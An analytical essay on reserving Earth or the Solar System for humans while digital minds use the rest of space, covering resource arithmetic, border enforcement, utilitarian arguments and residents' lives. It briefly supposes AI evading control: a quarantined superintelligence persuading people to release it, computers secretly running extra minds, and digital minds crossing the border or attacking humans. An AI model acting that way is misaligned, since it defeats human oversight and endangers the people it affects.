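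How strongly digital minds would object to a Solar System reserve depends on their patience. Ord estimates that the affectable universe loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in 5 billion. If the reserve forced digital minds to build their launchers around another star and delayed them by 10,000 years, they would lose one part in 500,000 of it. That would hardly matter to a mind that cared only about the eventual total, but the delay would matter a great deal to one that wanted to use the resources soon or feared that a rival would ignore the border and get ahead.

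Digital minds might at least be able to move using few resources. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond could in theory store about all the world's data along with the minds of everyone in Britain. Their slowest probe carries one 30-gram machine at half the speed of light. It weighs 35 tonnes, nearly all of it for slowing down, and launching it would take about 5 × 10²⁰ joules. Ord puts the power humanity now controls at 12 trillion watts, so the launch would use about 15 months' supply, or two and a half years' if the launcher wasted half the energy. The probe would reach the nearest star system in less than nine years and could start building there if it found suitable material.

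Digital minds might therefore be able to accept a Solar System reserve if people let an expedition leave before closing the border. But the minds negotiating the agreement, and the computers they ran on, would be inside the Solar System. To leave, they would have to spend a long journey in storage or send copies in their place.

Reserving only Earth would avoid this problem. Earth receives a tiny share of the Sun's light, but it has about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so the reserve would withhold more resources than its share of sunlight suggests. Lifting a kilogram from Earth into space takes at least 63 megajoules, compared with about nine from Mercury, so it would make sense to mine Mercury and the asteroids first. Earth's material would become more useful as those ran out.

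Elvis and Milligan show how suddenly exponential growth could exhaust the Solar System's resources. If a space economy's use of materials grew by 3.5% a year, it would double every 20 years. The economy would take 400 years to use an eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material, but only another 60 to use the rest. They conclude that humanity should never take more than an eighth while growth remains exponential. That limit would still leave plenty to use, since an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's estimated iron ore reserves.

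"How much of the Solar System should we leave as wilderness?" proposes that people use no more than an eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material. The limit applies to the total, so people could use more of one asteroid and leave another untouched. A human reserve could work the same way, with a quota for digital minds instead of a border around the Solar System. An eighth of the material would be plenty for a start. Mercury has only about 3% of the rocky planets' mass, so it would fit easily within the quota. But a swarm built from Mercury could capture most of the Sun's light, so digital minds would need a separate limit on energy.

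### What would cross the border

Whatever its size, a reserve would exchange things with its neighbours. Likavčan argues that planets are open systems, constantly exchanging matter with their surroundings, and that space exploration needs practical protocols more than absolute rules about leaving places untouched. A reserve would probably need protocols for these exchanges too, even if its founders began by drawing a border.

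The border would be hard to place. The Solar System has no obvious edge. Neptune is 30 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, but the outermost comets may be more than a light year away. De Garis thought his Cosmists might settle among those comets, so a border at Neptune could leave a colony of digital minds just outside. The Milky Way is more clearly separate from its surroundings, but it is about 100,000 light years across, so news of a breach on one side could take 100,000 years to reach the other. Ord also expects it to have merged with the Andromeda galaxy by about 150 billion years from now, which would mix the reserve's stars with stars from outside it.

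If the reserve ended at the edge of Earth's atmosphere, digital minds could mine the Moon away, and Earth would lose most of its tides. Adding the Moon to the reserve would deprive digital minds of little sunlight, since the Moon intercepts only about a thirteenth as much as Earth. Reserving all the space inside the Moon's orbit would take up about 3,600 times as much sunlight as Earth intercepts, but that is only one part in 600,000 of the Sun's output.

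Asteroids are more difficult, because one on a collision course would start outside any border near Earth. People would want to deflect it early, because a later attempt would need a much harder push. Changing its speed by two centimetres a second ten years before impact would shift its position by roughly the radius of Earth. People would need a right to act outside the reserve, or a guarantor willing to do it for them. Either arrangement carries a risk, because anyone who can deflect asteroids can also aim one at Earth.

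The 1967 Outer Space Treaty offers a small precedent. As Likavčan notes, it requires states to avoid harming Earth's environment by bringing in extraterrestrial matter. The clause is mainly about contamination during exploration. A reserve would need a broader version that also covered falling debris and redirected asteroids, and that bound digital minds as well as states.

The terms would have to keep solar collectors out of Earth's sunlight and restrict what digital minds sent through the space around the reserve. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* considers pushing probes with powerful beams instead of an accelerator, and warns that such a beam would be a massive hazard to other structures in the Solar System. A stray beam would also endanger Earth.

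A reserve could adapt a system that space agencies already have to control visitors and cargo. COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, sets rules for spacecraft returning from other worlds. Likavčan explains that samples from the Moon or an asteroid need no special measures on the return journey, because scientists do not expect to find life there. Samples from Mars, or from the icy moons Europa and Enceladus, would have to stay sealed during the journey and while scientists tested them. If the tests found anything that could replicate, the samples would have to stay in containment unless they were sterilized. No mission had come under these stricter rules when Likavčan wrote. A reserve could impose a similar quarantine on machines from outside, but a superintelligence, unlike a microbe, might persuade people to release it.

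A digital mind could also arrive by radio. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the connections in a human brain amount to about 100 terabytes of data, which a link carrying a billion bits a second could transmit in just over nine days. Baum and Owe accept that a reserve might restrict astronomy and space missions, but ordinary telescopes could also pick up a message, and blocking every signal from the sky would be impractical. The transmission would do nothing until someone received it and ran it on a computer. Keeping digital minds out would therefore mean controlling how people used receivers and computers inside the reserve, and someone would need the authority to inspect that equipment.

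## Is it right to keep Earth for humans if digital minds could do more good with it?

A rule that keeps digital minds off Earth needs a moral defence if they could do more good with the planet than people do. The rule is easy to defend if digital minds feel nothing, because excluding them would then wrong nobody. It is much harder to defend if their lives can go well or badly and the energy that supports one person could support far more happiness in a computer.

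### Beings with stronger claims than ours

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the "utility monster" in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most total well-being. The monster always gains more from a resource than other people lose by giving it up, so utilitarianism seems to imply that everyone should sacrifice themselves to it. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might build such beings. They prefer the name "super-beneficiary" because "monster" could be offensive.

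A digital mind might need far fewer resources than a person to live equally well. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Those lives might also be more pleasant. Human pleasure and pain evolved because they helped people reproduce, and the worst pains probably became stronger than the best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, while no single meal or mating can add nearly as many. An engineer could give a digital mind pleasures as intense as the worst pains, and leave out boredom. If well-being consists of getting what one wants, this would be even easier, because an engineer could build a mind whose only desire is already satisfied, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars.

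Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people. Running a mind faster requires roughly proportionally more hardware, so speed alone does not make it more efficient. But it would let a digital mind buy thousands of years of experience within one calendar year, which even the richest human cannot do.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an online commentary for Arb Research, doubts several of these routes. Shulman and Bostrom include fast copying, but the commentary argues that a large population is not necessarily efficient. It also argues that they give little evidence that digital minds would be cheaper to keep alive, and that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever, which would be a wonderful life only if pleasure were all that mattered. These criticisms are fair, but Shulman and Bostrom need only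 one route to work, and cheap computing is a strong candidate.

Shulman and Bostrom write that once super-beneficiaries existed, a simple utilitarian would have to "transfer all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish", unless people were still useful to them. Those resources would include Earth.

The problem also arises for people who reject utilitarianism. Many moral theories let people keep what they own, even if someone else would benefit more from it. But most people also believe a state should not discriminate when it hands out money. If a government paid the same basic income to every human and every digital mind, copying digital minds could drive the payment below what a human needs to survive. If it spent the money where it did the most good, it might buy a digital mind another year of life rather than a human another day.

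People could avoid the conflict by never creating super-beneficiaries. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people", and on that view nobody loses by never existing. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of this view would also give people no reason to protect future generations from climate change. The Arb commentary answers that someone could reject the strict version and still think that adding happy people is morally neutral. Advocates of a reserve cannot rely on either version, because they expect digital minds to fill the rest of space, and those minds would have claims whether or not anyone had a duty to create them.

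### A split that suits both sides

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans and super-beneficiaries could both do extremely well. They compare three policies for dividing all the available resources:

| Policy | Value to a utilitarian | Value to ordinary humans |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 0.1% of the maximum | 100% |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 100% | 0% |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | 99.99% | 90% or more |

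The values for the split come from Shulman and Bostrom. The 0.1% is based on the assumption that super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, and the zero is based on the assumption that humans would die out.

Each side would do better with the split than with an even chance of getting everything, from which it could expect only about half of its maximum. Humans would do better to accept the split unless their chance of getting everything was above 90%, and utilitarians unless theirs was above 99.99%. The same reasoning applies to a person who is unsure which of the two moral views is right. Shulman and Bostrom think such a person should probably set something aside for existing humans, even if giving everything to super-beneficiaries seems more likely to be right.

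The utilitarian figure is simple arithmetic, but the human figure assumes that total wealth is astronomical and that each addition to it benefits people less than the one before. The Arb commentary points out that Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they arrived at 90%. It adds that Bostrom had earlier suggested that people might discover expensive new ways to reach very high levels of well-being, which could let them keep benefiting from additional wealth for much longer.

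Ord's estimates of available starlight allow a rough test of the figure, using power as a proxy for wealth. The Sun's output is about 30 trillion times the power humanity now controls, so 0.01% of it would be about 3 billion times today's supply. If there is a point beyond which more wealth does almost nothing for people, that share would surely take them past it, and they would lose almost nothing from the split.

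Suppose instead that every doubling of wealth benefits people equally. Going from today's supply to the whole output of the Sun takes about 45 doublings. Humans who accepted 0.01% of that output would give up the last 13 doublings and get only about 70% of the possible gain. If the two sides were dividing the starlight of the whole affectable universe, the total would be about 111 doublings and humans would get 88% of the gain, which is close to Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 90%. Their figure is therefore plausible for dividing the universe but optimistic for dividing the output of one star.

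Shulman and Bostrom divide resources without assigning territory. A reserve on Earth alone would give humans far less than a 0.01% share of the Sun's output, which is 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Even if people could use all of Earth's sunlight, they would get about 14 of the 45 doublings. To match the 0.01% share, Earth's residents would need income from elsewhere. Humans could also receive their 0.01% without a reserve, for example as shares in companies run by digital minds. An argument for giving humans a share of resources is therefore not enough to justify reserving Earth for them.

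### Why not optimize Earth too?

A committed utilitarian would consider even a tiny reserve a waste. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the energy that supports 8 billion people could support nearly a trillion digital minds. Häggström's objection to Bostrom's Milky Way reserve also applies to Earth, because the loss would be just as large no matter how many other planets the digital minds had.

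Baum and Owe admit that this argument is logically sound if moral value is something to maximize. They compare using Earth for digital minds to turning a desert into a forest, which might be better than preserving the desert. They also find the case against speciesism, or favouring a species just for being that species, "absolutely compelling". So they cannot defend a reserve by saying that humans matter more just for being human.

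One argument for reserving Earth is that it would be unfair and too demanding to ask people to bring about their own deaths and those of everyone they love. This argument applies to whoever is alive when the choice arises, whatever their species, but it protects only them. It would allow a reserve to ban births and close when its last resident died.

Justifying a permanent reserve requires the stronger claim that there is value in keeping something good and familiar in existence, even when something better could replace it. Many people feel this way about old forests. Baum and Owe suggest that this value might be highest on Earth, because of its living things, and might exceed the value of optimizing the planet, while everywhere else optimizing might be worth more. In that case, their Earth-Cosmos Binary would be the best possible arrangement rather than a compromise. They do not say how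 anyone could measure the two values. The more efficient super-beneficiaries are, the greater the value of preserving Earth would have to be to justify the reserve.

Group prioritarianism tries to justify keeping humans by appealing only to well-being. It responds to an argument for replacing humans one at a time. Replacing a happy human with ten digital minds, each with 100 times as much well-being, raises both total and average well-being, and enough replacements would leave no humans. Giving extra weight to the worst-off individuals does not prevent this outcome, because the ten digital minds still add more than the one human they replace.

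Group prioritarianism gives the extra weight to groups. It adds up the well-being of humans and of super-beneficiaries separately, applies to each total a function that rises more and more slowly, and then adds the results:

*Overall value = g(well-being of super-beneficiaries) + g(well-being of humans)*

When super-beneficiaries already have enormous well-being, a little more for them adds less value than the same resources would add for humans. If *g* is the square root and super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient, the best share for humans is about 0.1%. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, it is 0.01%, as in Shulman and Bostrom's split. But if *g* is a logarithm, humans should get half of everything.

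The answer therefore depends heavily on a function that nobody knows how to choose. It also depends on what counts as a group. The theory would allow replacement again if everyone belonged to a single group, and it would become the theory it was meant to improve if each individual were a separate group. Uploads are hard to classify, since they might belong with humans because of their memories or with super-beneficiaries because of their efficiency. The theory rests on an appealing idea of fairness, but it supports giving humans a share of resources more directly than it supports keeping digital minds off Earth, because humans could receive 0.1% of all resources while sharing the planet with digital minds.

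Baum and Owe also discuss a more technical problem. If a future contains infinite value, adding or subtracting a finite amount does not change the total, so neither losing Earth nor saving it would change how good that future is. This problem affects any theory that adds up value across space and time, and it gives no reason to prefer optimizing Earth to preserving it.

### Agreement under uncertainty

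Baum and Owe also have practical reasons for a reserve. People who disagree about what to do with the cosmos might fight over it, possibly with nuclear weapons, so an arrangement everyone could accept would be worth having even if it were nobody's first choice. Baum and Owe suggest that many developers of advanced technology may want to preserve humans, while some favour radical optimization, and that perhaps all of them could agree to the Binary.

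An agreement to reserve Earth for humans would reduce opposition from people who oppose advanced AI because it threatens them. It would do little to reassure de Garis's Terrans, who would not trust a powerful artilect to stay away. Most of those affected would also have no part in making the agreement, including future people and digital minds that did not yet exist. Baum and Owe acknowledge this and say that the best substitute may be to have someone represent them. A representative for the digital minds would presumably ask why they should give up Earth.

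Their other practical argument is that a reserve provides insurance. Radical optimization might go wrong, as in the well-known example of an AI that is told to maximize happiness and fills the universe with smiley faces. Even if the smiley faces were worthless, a reserved Earth would still have its people and forests. A reserve also insures against moral error, since future generations may think today's idea of the good was badly mistaken.

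The insurance has two gaps. First, the border might fail as well, as Baum and Owe mention in a footnote. The two failures could easily happen together, because an AI that misunderstood "happiness" might also misunderstand "leave Earth alone". Second, they treat a failed optimization as worth nothing, but it could be worse than nothing. If a mistake filled the universe with suffering, one pleasant planet would hardly make up for it. Shulman and Bostrom want any compromise to include measures against the mass production of misery, and a plan to reserve Earth would benefit from including them too.

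A reserve might also help people choose well between a biological future and a virtual one, if *Sanctuary for Humans* is right that they would reason better without fearing for their lives. Without a guaranteed home, they may suspect that whoever shapes the future is too eager to do without humans, and so refuse to consider a virtual future at all. According to the essay, a virtual future could be thousands or millions of times better than a biological one if virtual lives are as valuable as physical ones, need fewer resources, and make the universe better the more of them there are. Even a small improvement in the decision would then easily justify reserving a solar system.

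But a sanctuary removes only the fear of death. A commenter on the essay distinguishes between humanity surviving and humanity keeping control of the future, and people who want their descendants to settle the galaxy would still have something to lose. Safety might also make people careless about the rest of the universe, since they would never have to live there. But it could make them more impartial, and courts prefer jurors with no personal stake in the verdict for that reason. The argument for a sanctuary is strongest as a reason to promise one early, before people decide what to do with everything else.

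Another way to deal with uncertainty is to delay. Baum and Owe mention proposals for a "long reflection", in which humanity would think carefully before doing anything irreversible in space. This would fit well with a reserve, since people could protect Earth first and leave the rest undecided. The Binary itself is still tentative. In *Publications*, a list on his website, Baum calls the version he published in the journal *Futures* in April 2026 "a rough proposal".

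### Should the rest of the cosmos be left alone?

Some environmental thinkers object to the other half of the Binary, the radical optimization of space. They see value in natural processes even on lifeless worlds, because those processes created everything, including life on Earth. On this view, such optimization would be vandalism on an enormous scale, even if Earth were spared.

Baum and Owe reply that Earth is clearly more valuable than a dead planet. Since almost nobody would want to turn Earth into another Mars, it seems good to turn other planets into Earths, or something better. This is persuasive about barren rock, but it does not answer everyone who wants to leave the cosmos alone. A person could agree that a better universe is possible and still doubt that anyone alive should try to design it. Likavčan describes a conservationist tradition that includes the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan's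 "planetocentric ethics". One worry in that tradition is that humans do not know how to help a planet reach its "fullest potential", and are not even good at managing ecosystems on Earth.

A superintelligence might have the competence that humans lack. But the genie in Baum and Owe's thought experiment does no moral reasoning, so humans still have to tell it what to aim for, and the worry about whether they are wise enough remains.

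People's aim for space need not involve digital minds. In *Greening the Universe*, Owe rejects both a "space technotopia" and a future that maximizes only intelligence and pleasure. The morally optimized future she imagines in space starts from Earth's rich and changing ecosphere. If people chose that aim, Earth would be the model for the rest of the cosmos, and there would be much less reason to replace it. The conflict over Earth is sharpest when people want to maximize something, such as pleasure, that digital minds produce with fewer resources than living things do.

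### Is the border a form of discrimination?

Baum and Owe reject the alternative of having people and digital minds share Earth. They accept that Earth's inhabitants might benefit from the help of radically optimized beings, and that those beings might enjoy having people around as pets or historical specimens. But they see little value in preserving life on Earth without preserving Earth too, and think that beings who liked humans as pets might enjoy them even more in a planet-sized wildlife preserve. They would allow the border to be somewhat blurry.

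That reply works for a mind that would want to rearrange the planet, but it works badly for an upload of somebody's grandmother who could run on a computer in her family's home. She might use less energy than she did in her biological body, and her family might want her to stay on Earth.

Shulman and Bostrom defend two principles that make it hard to justify sending digital minds away from Earth. The first is that two beings have the same moral status if they function identically and have the same conscious experience, even if one is made of neurons and the other of silicon. The second is that a difference in how they came into existence does not affect their moral status either. They do not discuss barring digital minds from Earth, but they ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. They urge anyone tempted to do so to remember the human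 groups that similar arguments once helped to oppress.

A defender of the border might reply that digital minds are not conscious. The Arb commentary notes that the principle about neurons and silicon allows for this, because the principle covers only beings with the same experience, and some theories hold that consciousness requires biology. If such a theory is true, the uploaded grandmother is not conscious, and so is not really the grandmother. But experts disagree about consciousness, and a permanent ban on these grounds would have to assume forever that digital minds are not conscious.

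Digital minds' ability to copy themselves is a better reason to treat them differently. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely limit births, perhaps with permits or a bond to cover each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, each might have to share a single vote with their copies. Since people would accept such rules for themselves, applying them to digital minds need not be discrimination. But this argument only justifies limiting copying and voting, not expelling someone who agrees to those limits.

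Humans also need Earth more than digital minds do. The Arb commentary notes that many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few people consider this unfair. It uses the comparison to defend a higher basic income for humans, but the same reasoning extends to land. A person dies without air, water and food, while a digital mind can live almost anywhere with power and cooling. This difference in need is probably the best moral argument for giving humans priority on Earth. It supports a complete ban only if digital residents would crowd people out, and a few million uploads with modest needs might not.

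Some people would defend the border by comparing it to a national one. States routinely do more for their own citizens than for foreigners, even poorer ones. Shulman and Bostrom reply that any principle based on community would also protect digital minds who had become part of it as colleagues, advisers or assistants. People might have closer ties to them than to strangers on the other side of the world. A border based on what a mind is made of also resembles a racial immigration law more than an ordinary visa rule.

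A fairer reserve would regulate what its residents could do, perhaps by setting the same limits on copying, thinking speed and physical power for everyone, including enhanced humans. Moravec's rule that people on Earth must stay "within broad human bounds" is close to this, and it could be extended to an upload who lived like a person. Anyone who refused the limits would have to leave, whatever their body was made of.

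Such limits would be hard to enforce, because a computer that appears to run one harmless mind might secretly run a thousand. Founders might therefore choose a complete ban as a safety measure, much as a government quarantines healthy travellers when it cannot tell who is infected. Such a ban can be legitimate, but only while no gentler method works. It should come with regular reviews, and it would no longer be justified if inspectors could check what a computer was running. It should probably also allow exceptions for emergencies, such as when a digital mind asks for refuge because its owner is about to delete it.

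The objection is strongest for digital minds that people make on Earth. Moravec's emigrants would choose to give up their place on the planet and receive money for it. A mind built in a laboratory in Ohio would have made no such choice, and might have friends and work there. Sending it into space would mean deporting it from the only home it had known. If digital minds already lived on Earth when a reserve was founded, the reserve would have to let them stay under the common limits or persuade them to go.

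The makers of digital minds might try to avoid the problem by building minds that prefer space. Shulman and Bostrom seriously consider a similar idea, designing digital minds that willingly support human privileges. They note that programmers have to give a mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral default. They also admit that many people would object to parents who engineered a child's desires before birth. A preference for space would be easier to defend if it also made the mind's own life better, and harder if its main purpose was to keep land free for the mind's makers.

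Founders could instead forbid anyone to create digital minds on Earth, so that nobody would have to be deported. This would burden human residents, because a dying person who could survive only as an upload would have to leave Earth or die.

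## What would the people living there gain and give up?

Residents would live under other rules besides a ban on uploading, but most writers on reserves say little about them. Moravec describes these rules in the most detail, while Baum and Owe do not specify most of them.

| Term | Moravec's plan | Earth-Cosmos Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A pension from birth | Left open |
| Health and lifespan | Any improvement within broad human limits | Possible improvements, none of them radical |
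| AI on Earth | Allowed, with built-in laws and limits on what companies can sell | Left open |
| Births | No rule | Left open |
| Government | Human voters only, mostly in small communities | Could stay as divided as it is now |
| Trade | Robot companies sell to people and pay tax | Left open |
| Space travel | Luxury trips anywhere in the Solar System | Possible limits on missions |
| Leaving for good | Allowed, with a severance payment | No human expansion beyond Earth's vicinity |
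| Returning | No right to live on Earth again | Left open |

Other proposals settle one term at most, such as Bostrom's permission for people in his preserve to become posthumans.

### Living without wages

Few residents could live by working. In the simple model behind Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a worker's wage depends on the number of workers (*L*), the stock of capital such as machines and buildings (*K*), and the state of technology (*A*):

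*Wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ*

The exponents *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1. If *a* is one half, having a hundred times as many workers cuts the wage to a tenth, unless more capital or better technology offsets the drop. Digital minds count as workers, and their makers could add them very quickly.

Moravec's pension would replace wages with an income fixed by law. He also mentioned an older idea from James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards. Albus suggested giving every citizen shares in trusts that owned the automated industries. A pension that nobody can sell is safer than shares, because people who squandered their shares could support themselves by working for somebody else only until machines did every job better.

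In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes how people might live off whatever property they had in an economy run by uploads, which he calls "ems". He summarised this scenario in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016). A typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a person. Ems would crowd into a few hot, dense cities, and their economy would double every month or so. Humans would all have to retire, but as a group they would be rich, because they would own much of what the ems' economy grew from. They would also control most of the rest of Earth. Hanson thinks ems could easily buy it but would not bother, as long as their cities had energy, raw materials and cooling.

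Hanson's scenario is an unusually detailed account of people living as pensioners beside a much faster economy, that of ems, or uploaded human minds. It does not describe a reserve, since no rule keeps the ems out and they have not left the planet. A six-month trip to Mars would feel like 500 years to a typical em. Hanson expected uploads to arrive first because he thought ordinary AI would need two to four centuries to do nearly all jobs. AI has advanced far faster than that, so uploads now look unlikely to come first. His economics would apply to any minds that were fast, cheap and easy to copy, but his hope that they would leave people in peace depends more on their being copies of humans.

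If the economy doubled every month, small differences in starting wealth would become enormous. Someone who invested $1,000 and kept pace with the economy would have about $4 million after a year, while someone who started with nothing would still have nothing. Hanson warns that people without assets, insurance or charity could starve. Growth would at least let donors help others with a smaller share of their wealth. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that after 16 doublings, 1% of American billionaires' wealth could pay for a grant worth $500,000 to everyone on Earth. At Hanson's pace that would take 16 months, and people who couldn't afford food would need help much sooner.

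Even people with savings might not keep pace. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) notes that nobody today can buy a stake in every new company, even within Silicon Valley. Businesses in the fastest-growing fields often need little outside money, and ordinary investors invest in the rest through several intermediaries who each take a cut. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, predicts that human investors would do very well at first, then lose ground as resources flowed to companies that ems controlled.

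Humans could own a shrinking share of wealth without becoming poor. Suppose their investments grew by 80% a month while the economy doubled every month. After two years, their share of all wealth would have fallen to about 8% of what it was, yet they would be more than a million times richer. Whether they could live well would depend mainly on the prices of land and energy, which the growing economy could bid up. The best economic argument for a reserve is that taking residents' land off the market would leave them needing only a modest income from outside, which is much easier to guarantee than a constant share of a rapidly growing economy.

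Hanson's retirees have no such protection, and their peace might be short. He names wars and revolutions among ems as the main long-run risk. A critic writing for Econlib (2016) argues that even a small risk of conflict with humans in each generation of ems adds up to a very high risk within one human generation. Ems running at a thousand times human speed would live through a thousand 30-year generations in 30 years. If every generation carried a 0.1% risk of an attack on humans, the chance of at least one attack would be 63%.

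Hanson hopes retired ems, who would run slowly and be as vulnerable to disorder as humans, would help humans keep the peace. He also expects the era to be brief. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says it might last only a year or two, but adds that he does not know what would follow. An era that short would cut the risk in this example to about 6%.

### Why a share of the Sun could not be spent on Earth

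A generous income from outside would run into a physical limit. Suppose an agreement gave humans 0.01% of the Sun's output, applying the share that Shulman and Bostrom suggest to a single star. That is about 3.8 × 10²² watts, or 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Balbi and Lingam's figures put present human energy use at about 20 trillion watts, so the share would be nearly two billion times as much. (Ord's lower estimate of present use makes it three billion.)

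The limit is waste heat. In Balbi and Lingam's model, the warming depends on how the added heat compares with the heat Earth already absorbs from the Sun:

*New temperature ÷ old temperature = (1 + added heat ÷ absorbed heat)^¼*

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and its average temperature is about 288 degrees above absolute zero. Adding 1% to the absorbed power would raise that temperature by a quarter of 1%, or about 0.7°C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases.

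The added heat would be 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 60 times present human energy use. Divided among 8 billion people, that is about 150 kilowatts each, perhaps 15 times what an average American uses now. Most people would consider that a luxury, but it is only about one part in 30 million of the promised share. If residents used the whole share on Earth, the planet's surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate the heat away.

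Solar panels on the ground would raise the limit a little. Balbi and Lingam's formula implies that ideal panels, which reflected and wasted nothing, would add only about three-tenths as much heat as a reactor supplying the same power. Residents could then use about 200 times as much energy as people do today for the same 0.7°C of warming. Real panels would do much worse. More importantly, the panels would run on sunlight that Earth already receives, so they would not use up any of the share. Power beamed down from collectors in space would add all its heat to the planet.

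Residents could still benefit from the rest of their share by spending it in space. They could own factories and computers there and import the products, since making a machine in orbit wouldn't heat Earth. They could also fund medical research there that used more power than Earth could safely handle. They could therefore be far wealthier than their energy use on Earth would suggest.

But this wealth would lie outside the border, in places where residents might not be allowed to go and under laws they did not make. A guarantor could keep every digital mind off Earth and still let someone seize the factories. Conversely, people with a secure share of the Sun but no reserved land might be rich and have nowhere to live. An agreement would need to guarantee the home and the wealth separately, and specify what happens if either guarantee fails.

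### Longer lives and fewer births

Residents could expect excellent medicine under either plan. Moravec imagined remedies for every physical or mental complaint, and robot physicians who could restore a person from fragments or from a digital recording. Restoring people from recordings would be hard to reconcile with a rule against uploads, because a recording detailed enough to rebuild someone's brain would contain almost everything needed to run that person's mind on a computer. A reserve would have to let hospitals store such recordings but forbid anyone to run them.

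Limits on enhancement would also be hard to write. Letting people improve their intelligence "within broad human bounds" might mean curing dementia or making everyone as clever as the cleverest person who ever lived. The same words could allow a lifespan of about 120 years, which a human has reached, or one of 1,000 years in an otherwise ordinary body. Shulman and Bostrom add that technology could make human lives feel much more pleasant, though for biological people this might take brain surgery or heavy drug use, and radical changes could destroy what makes someone the same person. Residents would probably never stop arguing about these limits, and they might be right to keep arguing, because no biological fact determines how much someone can change and still be human.

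Very long lives would force the reserve to control births, which the main proposals don't address. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that number held steady and nobody died, Earth would gain 13 billion people a century and have nearly 140 billion after 1,000 years. If they used enough energy to warm Earth by 0.7°C, each person would have about 9 kilowatts, close to what an average American uses today. Room and quiet would run short much sooner than energy. Residents could not all have both long lives and large families unless many of them left.

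The rules on AI would determine how much residents could do for themselves. Moravec would let robots serve as guards, detectives and doctors. Together with his limits on what companies could sell, the robots would keep residents very safe from one another, but they would also watch everyone constantly. A reserve that banned advanced AI would give people more privacy, but they would have to import new medicines from the digital minds outside or do without them.

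### Who would be in charge?

In some ways residents might govern themselves more than people do now. Moravec expected large countries to matter less once taxes on local robot industries could support a small community. People would sort themselves into "tribes", some living in a comfortable imitation of the past and others adopting customs more bizarre than any today. Each tribe could set its own taxes, up to what companies would tolerate. Baum and Owe also see no need for people on Earth to agree about values, and would let them remain as politically divided as they are now.

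Residents would have less control over the reserve's own rules than over other matters. Letting them vote to lift the limits on AI would allow a careless majority to create digital minds on Earth and end the reserve for everyone, but forbidding such a vote would leave later generations under a constitution they could not amend. Founders could require a very large majority, or several votes spread over decades, which would at least make any decision to end the reserve deliberate.

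Trade would be one-sided, because residents would make almost nothing that machines need. Their money would come from tax law in Moravec's plan and from property in Hanson's scenario. In both cases, they would depend on much more capable beings for goods and payments that they could not easily replace if those beings stopped sending them.

### What would people do all day?

Moravec was optimistic about human retirement because he thought people had evolved to be idle rich. Hunter-gatherers in a good climate, he noted, could find several days' food in an afternoon. His modern examples were Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil revenue and foreign labour had given citizens free health care and undemanding government jobs, and most of them seemed content. These examples show that people can enjoy easy lives, but they are weak evidence about life without any useful work,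 because the citizens with government jobs still had somewhere to go each day and the hunter-gatherers still had to find their food.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if their efforts served no practical purpose. According to philosopher Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom separates two problems. "Shallow redundancy" is the loss of jobs, which Bostrom thinks a culture of leisure could solve by teaching people to enjoy hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation. "Deep redundancy" arises because machines could also take over the things people do for their own benefit. Tiny robots could exercise a sleeping person's muscles, and an AI could add knowledge directly to a brain, so there would be no practical reason to train or study.

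A reserve could prevent part of this by restricting the technology. If brain editing were illegal, a resident who wanted to speak Portuguese would have to study it, but she would know that only the law made the effort necessary. Bostrom assumes that human nature would become fully malleable, so people in his utopia have options that an unenhanced resident would lack. Hammerton reports that some of Bostrom's answers rely on cognitive enhancement to fill lives with intense beauty and demanding challenges.

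AIs could also give ordinary people a purpose by designing tasks for them, which Bostrom calls "artificial purpose". Such tasks could be worth doing, just as a good puzzle is worth solving even though its setter knows the solution. It is harder to say whether such a life could be meaningful. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world, and a fully redundant person could not. Bostrom replies that it may be enough to be virtuous and to love the good things that exist. Hammerton notes that Bostrom does not systematically defend this view against its rivals.

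The problem may be smaller than it looks on a reserve, though, because parents would still raise children, friends would still need each other, and small communities would still have to govern themselves. Machines might do all of this better, but many people want these things from a particular person. Letting machines act as companions and teachers would put these relationships at greater risk than letting them run the factories.

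### Children, families and the right to leave

The most obvious loss would be the chance to expand into space. Baum and Owe think this loss would be modest, and note that people have sent only five probes out of the Solar System. But spaceflight is less than 70 years old, and the residents' descendants might spend millions of years watching others settle the galaxy.

Residents would also have to rely on others to defend them. A weapon that could stop a hostile digital mind would probably need another digital mind to operate it, and residents could not legally build such a mind if the reserve restricted AI. In Moravec's proposal, law-abiding robot companies would defend the planet.

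Founders could accept these terms for themselves, but their children would be born into them. All children are born under laws that somebody else chose, though most can at least hope to change those laws as adults or move to another country where people live in much the same way. Children born in a reserve with permanent rules could not change them, and moving away would mean leaving human society altogether.

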